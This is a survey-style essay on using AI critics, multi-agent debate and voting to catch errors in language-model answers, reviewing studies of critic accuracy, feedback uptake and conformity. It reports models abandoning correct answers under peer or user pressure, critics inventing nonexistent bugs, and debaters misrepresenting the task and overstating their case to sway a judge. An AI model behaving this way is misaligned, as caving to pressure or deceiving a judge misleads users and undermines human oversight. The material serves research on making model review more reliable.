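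Without an answer key, a team can still compare candidate critics by having a person settle a sample of the cases where they disagree with the author. This shows which candidate's objections are usually right, but it misses errors that the candidate and author share. The consistency floor can reveal some of those. To look for more, the person should also check some answers that both models accept. Gorbett and colleagues found it best to start with the answers where the less certain of the two models was least sure. Among the least certain tenth by this measure, 23% of claims were false, compared with 10% of all claims both models had accepted.

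## Giving criticism a forum and shared standards

Whoever sets up a review has to choose a critic, then decide what the critic sees, who reads its criticism, and what counts as a fault. Longino's conditions of recognised venues and shared standards cover the same decisions in human communities.

| Forum | What each party sees | Who settles the answer |
|---|---|---|
| One written review | The critic sees the question and the finished answer | Whoever receives the review |
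| Open debate | Every model sees all the others' latest answers | A vote over the last answers |
| Sparse debate | Every model sees the latest answers of a few others | A vote over the last answers |
| Central model | One model sees all the answers and writes a new one | The central model |
| Leader and helpers | The leader sees one helper's comments at a time | The leader |
| Debate before a judge | The judge sees the arguments for each side | The judge, often a person |

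CriticGPT, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), is a good example of written review. OpenAI trained this version of GPT-4 to review short Python programs written by ChatGPT. It attached each comment to a quoted passage of the program. One task was to write a function that opens files only inside a directory called "/safedir". ChatGPT's solution checked whether the file's path began with that name. CriticGPT pointed out that a directory with a similar name would also pass, and it quoted the check, so a reader can test the objection by looking at one line.

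Human reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some and kept others unchanged, but less often added their own. The model that wrote the work under review had no chance to reply. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that a single review may be much weaker than a multi-step procedure such as debate.

### The first multi-agent debates

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure that most later experiments copy. Several copies of a model first answer a question separately. Each copy then receives the others' answers, including their reasoning, and is asked to update its own. The exchange repeats for a fixed number of rounds.

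In one of their examples, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy of ChatGPT tried different values for the number of rubies and arrived at a total of 225 gems. The other calculated 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, which gives the correct total of 595. After reading this solution, the first copy accepted the 140 rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560, then reached 595 in the next round.

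A second example is better evidence for debate, because both debaters started out wrong. Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute. At 40% her computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and she has to start the download over. ChatGPT said the whole process would take 120 minutes, and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, said 100. After reading Bard's solution, ChatGPT worked out the right answer, 160, which a vote between 120 and 100 could not have produced.

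Du and colleagues tested three copies of GPT-3.5 over two rounds, on 100 problems of each kind:

| Accuracy | One answer | Self-review | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with six numbers | 67.0% | 72.1% | 69.0% | 81.8% |
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 75.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |

Debate's four-point lead over voting on GSM8K is about the size of the margin of error. Voting also seems to have used three answers per question, while debate generated at least six. When Huang and colleagues gave both methods the same number of answers, voting scored higher. Du and colleagues also noticed that debates nearly always ended in agreement, sometimes with every copy of the model confidently giving the same wrong answer.

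### Why exchanging answers may add nothing

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect little from debate. In its model, each agent holds a weight for each possible answer and gives an answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds one unit of weight to an answer for every agent that gave it, including itself.

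Let W be an agent's total weight and p the share on the right answer. Suppose that it sees n answers, of which c are right. Its new belief in the right answer is

(pW + c) / (W + n)

If the agents it sees believe in the right answer as strongly, on average, as it does, then the expected value of c is np. The agent's expected new belief is therefore (pW + np) / (W + n), which equals p. A lucky round raises the agent's belief and an unlucky one lowers it, but the expected change is zero. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale.

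If three agents each start with 6 units on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, each is right 60% of the time.

| Right answers among the three | Chance | Each agent's new belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 69.2% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 61.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 53.8% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 46.2% |

The new beliefs, weighted by how likely each one is, average exactly 60%, but a majority vote over the three first answers is right 64.8% of the time. A vote held after the exchange is right slightly less often, 64.6% of the time, because all three agents have read the same answers and now tend to be right or wrong together.

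The result assumes that an agent's belief matches the average belief of the agents it sees, which is reasonable for identical copies that all see one another. It also assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them, which is much more doubtful. In the download example, ChatGPT moved to an answer that neither debater had given, which counting cannot explain. The theorem therefore describes debaters that cannot tell a good argument from a bad one, and experiments are needed to show how well it fits real models.

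Voting helps only if the right answer is the one the agents are most likely to give. If they give the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, adding voters makes that wrong answer more likely to win.

### Testing debate against a vote

Choi and colleagues ran five copies of a model on seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense.

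| Average accuracy | One answer | Best form of debate | Vote over five first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

The vote beat debate even though it used only the answers the models gave before debating. For Qwen, however, the entire gap comes from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six sets, debate leads 73.4% to 73.2%. For Llama, the vote still leads by more than two points when arithmetic is excluded.

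The arithmetic result doesn't fit the theorem well either. With a third round of open debate, Qwen's score dropped to 67%, below the 81.4% for a single answer. If debate had been neutral, the score should have stayed between those for a single answer and the vote, so the debate must have lowered it. Choi and colleagues limited each response to 512 tokens, which may have cut some of them short.

Of the debate formats, the one in which a central model rewrote all the answers gave the worst averages for both models tested, probably because one mistake by the central model could override four right answers. Letting each copy see only some of the other copies' answers gave about the same averages as open debate.

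Choi and colleagues also tried a version in which an agent that gave the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. After five rounds of open debate, Qwen's average was 82.9%, compared with 70.8% for ordinary debate. This version needs the answer key, and it sets the damage rate to zero by design. When agents instead kept any answer that matched the majority, two rounds brought the average to 76.3%, better than ordinary debate but slightly worse than a plain vote.

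### Training models to examine reasons

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, extend the theorem to agents that do examine the reasons. Besides counting answers, each agent adds m units of weight according to its own assessment of the arguments. Let δ be the weight that this assessment puts on the right answer, minus the mp units it would put there if it merely repeated the agent's current belief. The expected new belief is then

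p + δ / (W + m + n)

In the example with three agents, suppose that each assessment adds 2 units, with 80% of them on the right answer. The right answer then gets 1.6 units, compared with 1.2 if the units were split according to the current belief, so δ is 0.4 and the expected belief rises from 60% to 62.7%. If δ stays the same, the next round adds 2.0 percentage points and the one after that adds 1.6, because the new evidence has to shift more accumulated weight. If the agent's assessments are worse than its existing belief, δ is negative and debate makes the agent less accurate.

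Liu and colleagues tried to raise δ by training. The model wrote eight answers to each maths problem. It then read two of them in random order, typically one with its most common result and one with its second most common, and answered again. A program checked the answers from both rounds against the answer key and rewarded the correct ones. They compared the outcome with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems, using five copies of Qwen3-8B and four maths tests.

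| Average accuracy | Vote over five first answers | Vote after one round of debate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 54.2% | 53.6% |
| Debate training | 56.7% | 61.6% |

The exchange lost 0.6 points without debate training, about what the theorem predicts, but gained 4.9 points with it. This is good evidence that models can learn to use each other's reasoning.

The debate generates ten answers and the vote only five, so this comparison doesn't show that debate is the best use of computing time. The main results don't include a vote over ten answers, but they do include larger votes by the same trained model on the three smaller tests. With 32 answers, voting scored 93.6%, 43.4% and 34.4% on those tests, while debate scored 88.0%, 37.9% and 32.2%. On the fourth test, a vote over four answers scored 88.4% and debate scored 88.2%.

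Another approach is to debate only when it is likely to help. Hu and colleagues proved in 2025 that debate can beat a vote if, among other conditions, at least one agent starts with an answer that fits the truth. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, argue that this result is compatible with the theorem of Choi and colleagues because the two describe different situations. In their system, a leader answers alone and stops if the probabilities of the words in its answer suggest high confidence. Otherwise, a challenger, a supporter and an expert respond in turn, and the leader can stop after any of them.

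On 500 competition maths problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 87.2% this way and used about 1,100 tokens per problem. A vote over seven answers scored 86.4% and used 5,200, while ordinary debate scored 74.8% and used 11,800. The lead over voting is only four problems, so the main benefit is using fewer tokens. Yoa and colleagues also prove that their system improves on the leader alone, but they assume that receiving only wrong advice does not, on average, make the leader worse. That assumption has to be tested for each model.

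### Mixed teams with equal budgets

Debates between copies of one model may be an unfair test, because the copies can add little to each other's answers. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) tested 80 teams of three different open models on arithmetic, GSM8K, exam questions and common sense. Each team debated for three rounds, producing nine answers. For comparison, the same three models gave nine separate answers and took a majority vote.

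The debates averaged 88.4% and the votes 89.4%, a gap with a 95% confidence interval of 0.5 to 1.6 points. A second set of problems gave almost the same gap. When the debaters were copies of one model, voting scored higher on common sense, and the other three tasks showed no clear difference. Debate also required processing 3.4 times as much text, because every model has to read what the others wrote.

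Across the experiments, agents in the discussions changed wrong answers to right ones in 7.6% of cases and right answers to wrong ones in 4.0%, so they did better than the neutral agents in the theorem. Mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies. But sampling more answers and voting was at least as effective as discussion. Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange, which raised accuracy from 84.6% to 87.2% in ten mixed teams, and further rounds added nothing.

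Giving copies different personas did not help these models. Three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 points on every task with room for improvement, and more varied personas recovered only part of the loss. This counts against Singer and Garzino Demo's suggestion that roles can replace a second underlying model. Choi and colleagues got a more promising result in medicine, where a team with personas such as doctor and psychologist scored 84.2% after debating and 82.4% by voting, but the difference was five questions out of 272.

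Ferreira and colleagues also found a technical fault that may have affected other debate experiments. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. As the debates grew longer, some models had no room left to write and returned empty answers, which the scoring program marked as wrong. In the comparison between copies of one model, this made debate look 1.84 points worse than voting. With larger windows, the gap shrank to 0.06 points.

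All these models are fairly small, and the tasks mostly have short answers that a program can compare. For tasks like these, a vote over separate answers is the first thing to try, or one exchange between the models if there is reason to think they can learn from each other. A vote can't choose among five essays or software designs, because no two will be the same. A written review is a better starting point for such work, and most of the evidence against debate doesn't apply to it.

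### Judges and a readable record

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a form of debate in which models argue in front of a human judge. The debate is meant to help a person decide what to believe, so a vote among the models would not replace it. Early tests used questions about short stories that the judges had not read, so the debaters knew things the judges did not. Ferreira and colleagues, summarising earlier work, write that debate has succeeded most clearly under such conditions.

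This format also requires somebody to read the arguments. When a debate ends in a vote, usually nobody looks at anything except the result. Five models that debate for three rounds after their first answers produce 20 messages, and some of the models that Ferreira and colleagues tested wrote tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning in a single turn. Even if a log that long is published in full, people are unlikely to read it.

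A more useful record would be short enough for the user to read. It could contain each model's first answer, each objection with the passage it concerns, the author's reply, and the final decision. The first answers are worth keeping even when the models end up agreeing, because they show whether the models agreed from the start. In the download example, they would show that no model gave the final answer of 160 minutes before the exchange, which is a reason to check it.

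### Splitting up "Is this correct?"

The simplest standard that a critic can apply is the bare question of whether an answer is correct. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, compared it with a series of more specific checks. They had Qwen3-4B write eight solutions to each of many maths problems and then judge them itself. In the staged version, a solution had to pass three checks:

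- **Cycle consistency:** the model reads only the solution, works out what question it answers, and compares that with the real question.
- **Facts and logic:** the model looks for false statements and faulty steps.
- **Correctness:** the model judges whether the final answer is right.

The model made each judgement five times, and a solution passed only if every judgement was favourable. Lee and Liang then trained the model on the passing solutions and tested it on two new competitions.

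| Accuracy after training | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2025 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 59.3% | 39.3% | |
| Solutions that passed the bare question | 64.7% | 43.7% | 4.9 points |
| Solutions that passed the staged checks | 69.3% | 46.0% | 8.4 points |

The first check targets an error that a critic given only the bare question can easily miss. If a solution misreads the problem but reasons well from there, a critic who follows the reasoning may accept it. Reconstructing the problem from the solution gives the critic a chance to notice that the solution addresses the wrong one.

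But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of naming the checks, because the staged version was also a stricter filter, requiring 15 favourable judgements where the bare question required only five. Asking the bare question 15 times would have been a fairer comparison. The scores measure the performance of a model trained on the accepted solutions, not the accuracy of the verdicts, and the same model wrote and judged the solutions. The staged checks also need many model calls, up to 168 to check eight solutions when a user asks a question.

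Even so, a named check produces an objection, such as "this solves a different problem", that the author or a user can confirm or reject.

### Finding more faults and inventing them

A standard also has to set how much a missed fault matters compared with a false alarm. McAleese and colleagues describe two reviews of the same faulty program. One finds a serious bug but also makes a false claim, and the other makes two minor but true complaints. Which review is better depends on how it will be used, so they asked people to rate separately whether a review covered all the serious problems, whether it caught a particular known bug, whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints, and how helpful it was overall.

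To get programs with known bugs, researchers training a critic model paid programmers to insert subtle bugs and describe them. Raters judging reviews of the programs agreed with each other more when they had these descriptions. The critic was much worse without the inserted bugs in its training data, possibly because the raters' judgements of reviews of other programs were too inconsistent to learn from. A list of criteria may therefore need worked examples for reviewers to apply it consistently.

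CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than experienced programmers, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. On errors that ChatGPT made itself, raters preferred the models' reviews to human ones 63% of the time. But the models also reported far more nonexistent problems than people did.

Longer reviews had more of both. Suppose each comment has a 30% chance of naming the bug that matters and a 20% chance of being invented, independently of the others. A review with two comments catches the bug 51% of the time and contains an invention 36% of the time. With five comments, the figures are 83% and 67%. McAleese and colleagues controlled this by generating many candidate reviews and choosing the one with the highest value of

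quality score + bonus × number of quoted passages

where a second model, trained on the raters' preferences, supplied the quality score. A larger bonus produced longer reviews that found more faults and invented more. They write that they do not know which setting is best for their purpose, which was to improve the data used to train ChatGPT.

How many comments a critic should make depends on who acts on them. A long list is reasonable if a person or a test suite checks each comment. A short list is safer if the author model revises its answer after every comment, because fixing an invented problem can make the answer worse. Teams of people working with CriticGPT found about as many problems as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer.

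The critic was also useful outside programming. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated flawless. In 24% of the cases where it reported a problem, a second person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critic, second raters marked such answers down 6% of the time. Part of the difference may come from the critique persuading raters, who knew what the critic had objected to.

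### When the standard itself is disputed

People can agree more easily on whether a program opens the wrong file than on what makes research good. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, examines proposals for AI systems to review scientific papers and separates integrity checks from judgements of scientific value. Integrity checks include verifying that the cited papers exist and that the published code reproduces the published numbers. A paper that fails these checks has a clear problem, but one that passes may still be poor.

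Hullman found 23 recent papers that link machine-detectable features to research quality. Many go beyond integrity checks and treat features such as successful replication as signs of good science. She argues that these signs are too unreliable to use as filters. A false result can replicate every time, for instance if a model keeps scoring well on a benchmark because the test questions leaked into its training data. Replication can also fail when the effect is real, because the new study is too small to detect it.

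Another proposed sign is whether a result holds up across many reasonable ways of analysing the same data. Appearing in 80% of the analyses does not mean that a result is 80% likely to be true, because somebody chose which analyses to include and they are not a random sample.

She also shows that how useful a signal is depends on the question. In a statistical model fitted to psychology studies, knowing whether a result had replicated helped to judge how strong the effect was relative to the noise, but added nothing useful for judging whether the effect was in the right direction. This is close to Carole Lee's warning about using measures for purposes they weren't designed for.

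Hullman argues that leaving the final decision to a person does not solve the problem, because a busy reviewer is unlikely to work out what a warning means if the developers of the check cannot explain it. Citing Longino, she argues that scientific standards depend on a community's values and can conflict. She proposes that developers state the assumptions behind each check so that others can dispute them. Her example is the test of many analyses, but the same headings also work for a simpler rule, such as requiring a source for every factual claim in a model-written briefing.

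| What the developer states | Example |
|---|---|
| The quality of interest | The claims in the briefing are true |
| The signal | The share of claims with a source |
| The decision it affects | Briefings below 90% go back to the author |
| Why the signal should help | True claims are easier to find sources for |
| When it fails | The source exists but does not support the claim |
| How readers may misinterpret it | They take "95% sourced" to mean "95% true" |
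| How authors may adapt | They add weak sources or leave out useful inferences |

Anyone who reads the completed table can object to a specific line. A critic could point out, for example, that the rule penalises a sound conclusion drawn from two sourced facts. Without the table, the critic would see only that the briefing scored 85%.

### Opening a standard to criticism

Models are unlikely to raise such objections unprompted if they have all learned the same idea of a good answer. CriticGPT learned from the preferences of paid raters, so it would tend to miss any fault those raters regularly overlooked. Hullman cites experiments by Baumann and colleagues in which AI reviews of papers for a 2026 machine-learning conference varied less than human reviews. When AI reviewers agree because of similar training, their agreement may be mistaken for a sign of a clear standard.

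A written standard does not guarantee agreement either. Ferreira and colleagues had judges from two developers check the claims in model-written biographies against reference articles. The results depended more on who developed the judge than on its size, and the harm from personas was statistically significant only when Google's Gemma was the judge. Such disagreements are useful because they show where the instructions are open to interpretation. A person can review the disputed claims, then make the rule more precise or decide that one judge is misapplying it.

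Disagreement between models will not reveal an assumption they all share. One way to look for such an assumption is to show the intended user some answers that the review rejected and some that it accepted, without the verdicts. If the user would have been happy with many of the rejected answers, the review is probably applying the wrong standard. Someone from another field could also judge the answers, which is closer to the outside criticism that Longino recommends.

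The critic also needs a separate place to object to the requirements. Its prompt can have it list faults in the answer under one heading and problems with the requirements under another, to keep Lari's two levels of criticism apart. The second list goes to the user, and the requirements stay fixed until the current review is over. If the user then accepts a change, the revised requirements should be tested on the old cases again, including good answers that the previous version rejected.

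## Getting sound criticism accepted and unsound criticism refused

A critic's objection has no effect until the author acts on it. The author should correct the answer if the objection is right, and keep the answer, ideally explaining why, if the objection is wrong. Longino's condition of uptake allows for both responses. Language models can reject sound objections or accept unsound ones, and some do both.

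### Separating the critic's part from the author's

The repair rate r and the damage rate s both combine the critic's work with the author's. To separate them, let t be the share of wrong answers that the critic flags and f the share of right answers that it flags. Let u be the share of flagged wrong answers that end up right, and v the share of flagged right answers that end up wrong. If the author leaves unflagged answers alone, then

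r = t·u and s = f·v

(Here t and f count objections. In the formula for verifier gain, the same letters counted acceptances.) Accuracy after the review is therefore

a(1 − f·v) + (1 − a)·t·u

If a critic flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, an author who gets 800 of 1,000 answers right will receive 120 sound objections and 80 unsound ones.

| | Accuracy before | u | v | Repaired | Spoiled | Accuracy after |
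|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 84 | 24 | 0.860 |
| Author repairs half as often | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 42 | 24 | 0.818 |
| Author gives in to most unsound objections | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 84 | 72 | 0.812 |
| More accurate author | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 21 | 28.5 | about 0.943 |

The critic is equally good in every row. In the first three, whether the review gains six points or little more than one depends only on the author's response. In the last row the review does harm, because an author that is right 95% of the time gets 95 unsound objections and only 30 sound ones. That author would break even with the same u only if it spoiled no more than 22% of the right answers that the critic flags.

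An author can agree with a criticism and still fail to fix the answer, so a low u does not always mean stubbornness.

### Feedback written with the answer in hand

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models use criticism that is nearly always sound. The study tested three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, on nine tasks. After each wrong answer, the model got feedback and tried again with its earlier attempts in the prompt, for up to ten rounds. Models were never asked to revise a right answer, so the results provide evidence about u but not v.

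There were three levels of feedback. The simplest was only a notice that the answer was wrong. For the second, the model itself explained the error after seeing the correct answer and, if there was one, a worked solution. For the third, GPT-4.1 mini explained the error using the same information. A filter removed the final answer from the feedback before the model tried again.

Better feedback helped a great deal. With GPT-4.1 mini's explanations, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on the 2024 AIME, 26.7 points more than when it learned only that its answers were wrong. But every model levelled off below its target, the score that Jiang and colleagues estimate for a model that made full use of the feedback. The best models fell 15 to 25 points short on AIME and 3 to 8 points short on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. (The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so the larger shortfall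 is about five to seven problems.)

GPQA questions are multiple-choice with four options, so a program that crossed out each rejected option would always be right by the fourth try. Maverick, told only that its answers were wrong, reached just 85.9% after ten rounds. Models often kept returning to the same one or two options.

Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, classify the errors that the two Claude versions never fixed on four of the tasks. o4-mini classified between 63% and 100% of them as "feedback resistance", meaning that the feedback was good and the model failed to use it. Some of these failures may come from a lack of skill rather than the stubbornness the term suggests. On multiplication with unfamiliar rules, no model scored above 20% after ten rounds.

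One of the published examples of resistance to feedback is doubtful. When asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, Llama 4 Scout answered wheat and cited Norman Borlaug, who bred high-yielding varieties. The feedback hinted at a different cereal, but Scout repeated its answer and its reason. Histories of this revolution usually start with Borlaug's work on wheat in Mexico, so the answer key may be wrong and Scout may have been right to keep its answer.

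Jiang and colleagues looked for causes of this shortfall and ruled out most of them. Models that were more confident in their first answers were no worse at correcting them. Models did not resist feedback more on familiar subjects, judged by Wikipedia page views, or on problems that take more steps to solve. Different models also got stuck on different questions, so a shared set of bad questions cannot explain the shortfall.

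Making the model's answers more random with each round barely helped. Generating 25 answers and discarding any that had already failed worked better, though scores still fell short of the target. But if a critic wrongly rejects a right answer, a model using this method will avoid that answer from then on.

In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) tested eight small models, of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on maths and logic questions. After a wrong answer, the model saw its own reasoning and the right answer, wrote a hint that did not reveal the answer, and then tried the question again with only the hint. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.4 percentage points. For a model that started at 60%, a gain of that size would correct 11% of its errors, and some of those corrections may be luck.

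This result is weaker evidence about the uptake of criticism than it seems. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan found many of the hints too general, illogical or empty, and gains were smaller when hints were longer. Much of the failure therefore came from how the criticism was written. The average also includes runs limited to 256 tokens, which is very little room for a reasoning model.

### Giving up right answers

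*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes how a Qwen model and a Llama model responded to the same pushback after right and wrong answers. The models changed 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers to wrong ones, but corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong answers. If a critic challenged every answer this way, either model's accuracy would fall unless it started below about 25%.

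A critic normally gives reasons, and those can mislead too. For *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had models write arguments for wrong options on exam questions. They showed each argument to a model that had just answered the question correctly, without saying that anyone disagreed with its answer. The seven models tested, all with their reasoning modes off, abandoned between 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3% (Llama-3.1-8B) of their right answers. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%.

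The model being challenged accounted for 76.7% of the variation in these rates, and the model making the argument for only 12.0%. Changing the critic will therefore do little to protect an author that gives in easily. The choice of argument still mattered. When Nikeghbal and colleagues picked the most effective argument for each question from all the models, Qwen3.5-9B's rate rose from 45.8% to 69.4%. GPT-5.1 wrote more of these arguments than any other model, although it was among the hardest to mislead. A strong critic's false objections could be harder to resist than a weak critic's, even if it raises fewer of them.

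Telling a model that it had written the argument in an earlier session made it give up right answers more often, by 7.1 points on average and 18.7 at most. So it is probably best not to present criticism as the model's own earlier work.

### Following a wrong majority

In a debate, each model is both author and critic, and may face several objections at once. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) compared majority votes before and after two rounds of debate in ten teams of three models. The models differed widely in ability. Working alone on the MMLU exam questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 82.6%, Llama-3.1-8B 55.6% and Mistral-7B 34.0%.

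| Vote before → after debate (%) | CommonSenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

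Debate lowered the score of all ten teams on CommonSenseQA, seven on MMLU and four on GSM8K. Many of the changes are too small to mean much, since each score comes from five runs of 100 questions. The large losses were in teams with weak members.

In Wynn and colleagues' debates, more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Ferreira and colleagues found the opposite in their debates, so this is not true of debate in general. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues also tried promising the models a payoff for each correct answer, but this did not reduce the harmful changes and in many cases increased them.

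Real debates mix good arguments with bad ones. To control what a model hears, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, wrote the messages of six simulated peers, who named an answer and gave no reasons. The results amount to values of u and v for a unanimous group:

| | Wrong answers corrected when all six peers are right (u) | Right answers abandoned when all six peers are wrong (v) |
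|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.2% | 95.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.0% | 79.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.9% | 61.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.0% | 18.4% |

Qwen went along with the group almost every time, while Gemma rarely changed its answer. Testing only with correct peers would make Qwen look excellent at accepting criticism.

The title's claim that models are easier to mislead than to correct depends partly on the baseline. Peers who all gave the same wrong answer raised the average rate of harmful changes from 15.6% to 62.9%, while peers who all gave the right answer raised the rate of helpful changes from 32.7% to 51.5%. But in the baseline, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the group already leaned towards the right answer. This kept harmful changes low and helpful ones high. Qu and colleagues add that the questions a model first gets wrong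 are probably harder.

Instructions to reach agreement can cause the same problem. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models look for mistakes in other models' work. When a strong model debated a weaker one to reach consensus, the strong one gave up correct judgements, and the pair scored close to the average of the two. Competitive debate was worse, because the debaters misrepresented the task and overstated their case to win over the judge.

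### The cost of making an author firmer

The obvious remedy for a model that gives in too easily to criticism is to tell it to stand firm. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, tested this on 23 open models. Each model answered alone and then saw four simulated peers agree on a different answer. On MMLU, the models kept 74.9% of their right answers when the peers were wrong, and corrected 59.6% of their wrong answers when the peers were right.

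Five prompts that demanded an immediate answer made models keep more right answers but also accept fewer corrections. With Reflection, the strongest published prompt, models kept an extra 7.9% of the right answers under challenge but missed 15.3% of the possible corrections. Hussain and Nielbo wrote one of the five to favour neither side, and it had the same effect. A confident wrong peer and a confident right one look alike to the model being challenged, so the wording of a prompt cannot help it choose between them.

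By these figures, Reflection helps only if unsound objections outnumber sound ones by more than about two to one. With the imaginary critic above, it would leave the 80% author with about 12 fewer right answers in 1,000 and the 95% author with about three more. The exact numbers will differ for a critic that gives reasons, but an accurate author generally gains more from being firm.

Recent commercial models differ in the same way. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models claims that contradicted their default answers. Half of the claims were right. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of the claims when they came from the user and 98% when they came from a source described as reliable. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% and 27%. Opus would do better on a test of deference to users, but it also ignored most of the claims from reliable sources, including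 correct ones. Prompts that warned models only about deferring to users also made them less willing to accept reliable sources.

Training can have the same side effect. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep correct answers under pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, the rate at which it gave in fell by 32.9 points, but the rate at which it corrected its errors when shown good evidence also fell, by 53.7 points. Training it on both skills together still reduced giving in by 26.4 points, without making it less likely to correct its errors.

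Some models can already distinguish evidence from mere pressure. On questions about little-known people and things, Qwen3-8B abandoned 6.1% of its right answers when a user suggested a wrong one, but corrected 59.2% of its wrong answers when given a reference note. The two messages differed in content, so the model had a basis for treating them differently.

### Ways to improve uptake

There is good evidence that **locating the error** raises u. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, detailed feedback raised the Llama models' AIME scores by 27 to 33 points compared with feedback that said only "wrong". The detailed feedback also suggested how to proceed, so location was only part of the help. However, Tyen and colleagues found that location alone repaired more errors than a random restart. In both cases the location came from someone who knew the answer. Li found that a model's own guesses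 about location, which were often mistaken, could make repair less likely. An objection to a specific line still gives the author something definite to check and refute.

**Evidence that the author can check** is the best-supported way to improve both u and v. Hussain and Nielbo asked models to work through the question before responding to their peers. On subjects such as maths and physics, where a model can often derive the answer, models kept 7.2 points more of their right answers and made 9.6 points more corrections. On subjects that depend on recall, it made no clear difference. Hussain and Nielbo suggest that a search or a tool could provide the missing check, but did not test this.

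Giving a reason is not enough by itself, because persuasive reasons can raise v too. When the wrong peers added a one-line rationale, models followed them slightly more often (24.9% instead of 22.8% on MMLU). When the peers sounded certain, models followed them less often (18.6%). How evidence is presented also matters. Ma and colleagues found that all four of their models corrected fewer errors when the same reference note was framed as the user's opinion. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell from 60.7% to 53.9%. A critic should therefore quote its source and keep the quotation separate from its own view.

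Chen, Niu and colleagues built such a rule into their own form of debate. A program checks that each quotation matches the original text exactly, and debaters look for weaknesses in their own claims. Of the debate formats they compared, only this one did better on average than the stronger model alone. They changed the debaters' goal at the same time, so the improvement may not come from the quotation check. The check also confirms only that the words are in the text, and a real quotation can still fail to support the objection.

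**Requiring a reply to each point** is sensible but has little direct evidence. It would stop an author from silently skipping an objection, and a person could see which ones it rejected and why. But a model can write a plausible reply to anything. When Qu and colleagues asked models to reflect on the whole exchange before giving a final answer, the models became less willing to make any change, helpful or not. A better reply format would have the author report what it checked and what it found, such as the result of running the disputed line of code. A fair test would give two groups of authors the same objections, require replies from only one group, and measure both u and v.

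**Using a fresh author** means giving the question and the criticism to a new copy of the model that has not seen the old answer. One reason to try this comes from *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), which found that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview became more confident in an answer because they had chosen it. The same models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted their answer, so removing the old answer might remove this extra confidence but leave them just as easy to mislead. The small models that Igitkhanian and Arakelyan tested were fresh authors in this sense, and they still gained little.

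A fresh author also loses whatever was good in the old answer. That hardly matters for a short calculation, but rewriting a long program to fix one fault could introduce several more. A compromise is to have the new copy work out the disputed step before it sees the old version or the objection. If it agrees with the critic, the original author has a better reason to change the answer.

### What a changed answer shows

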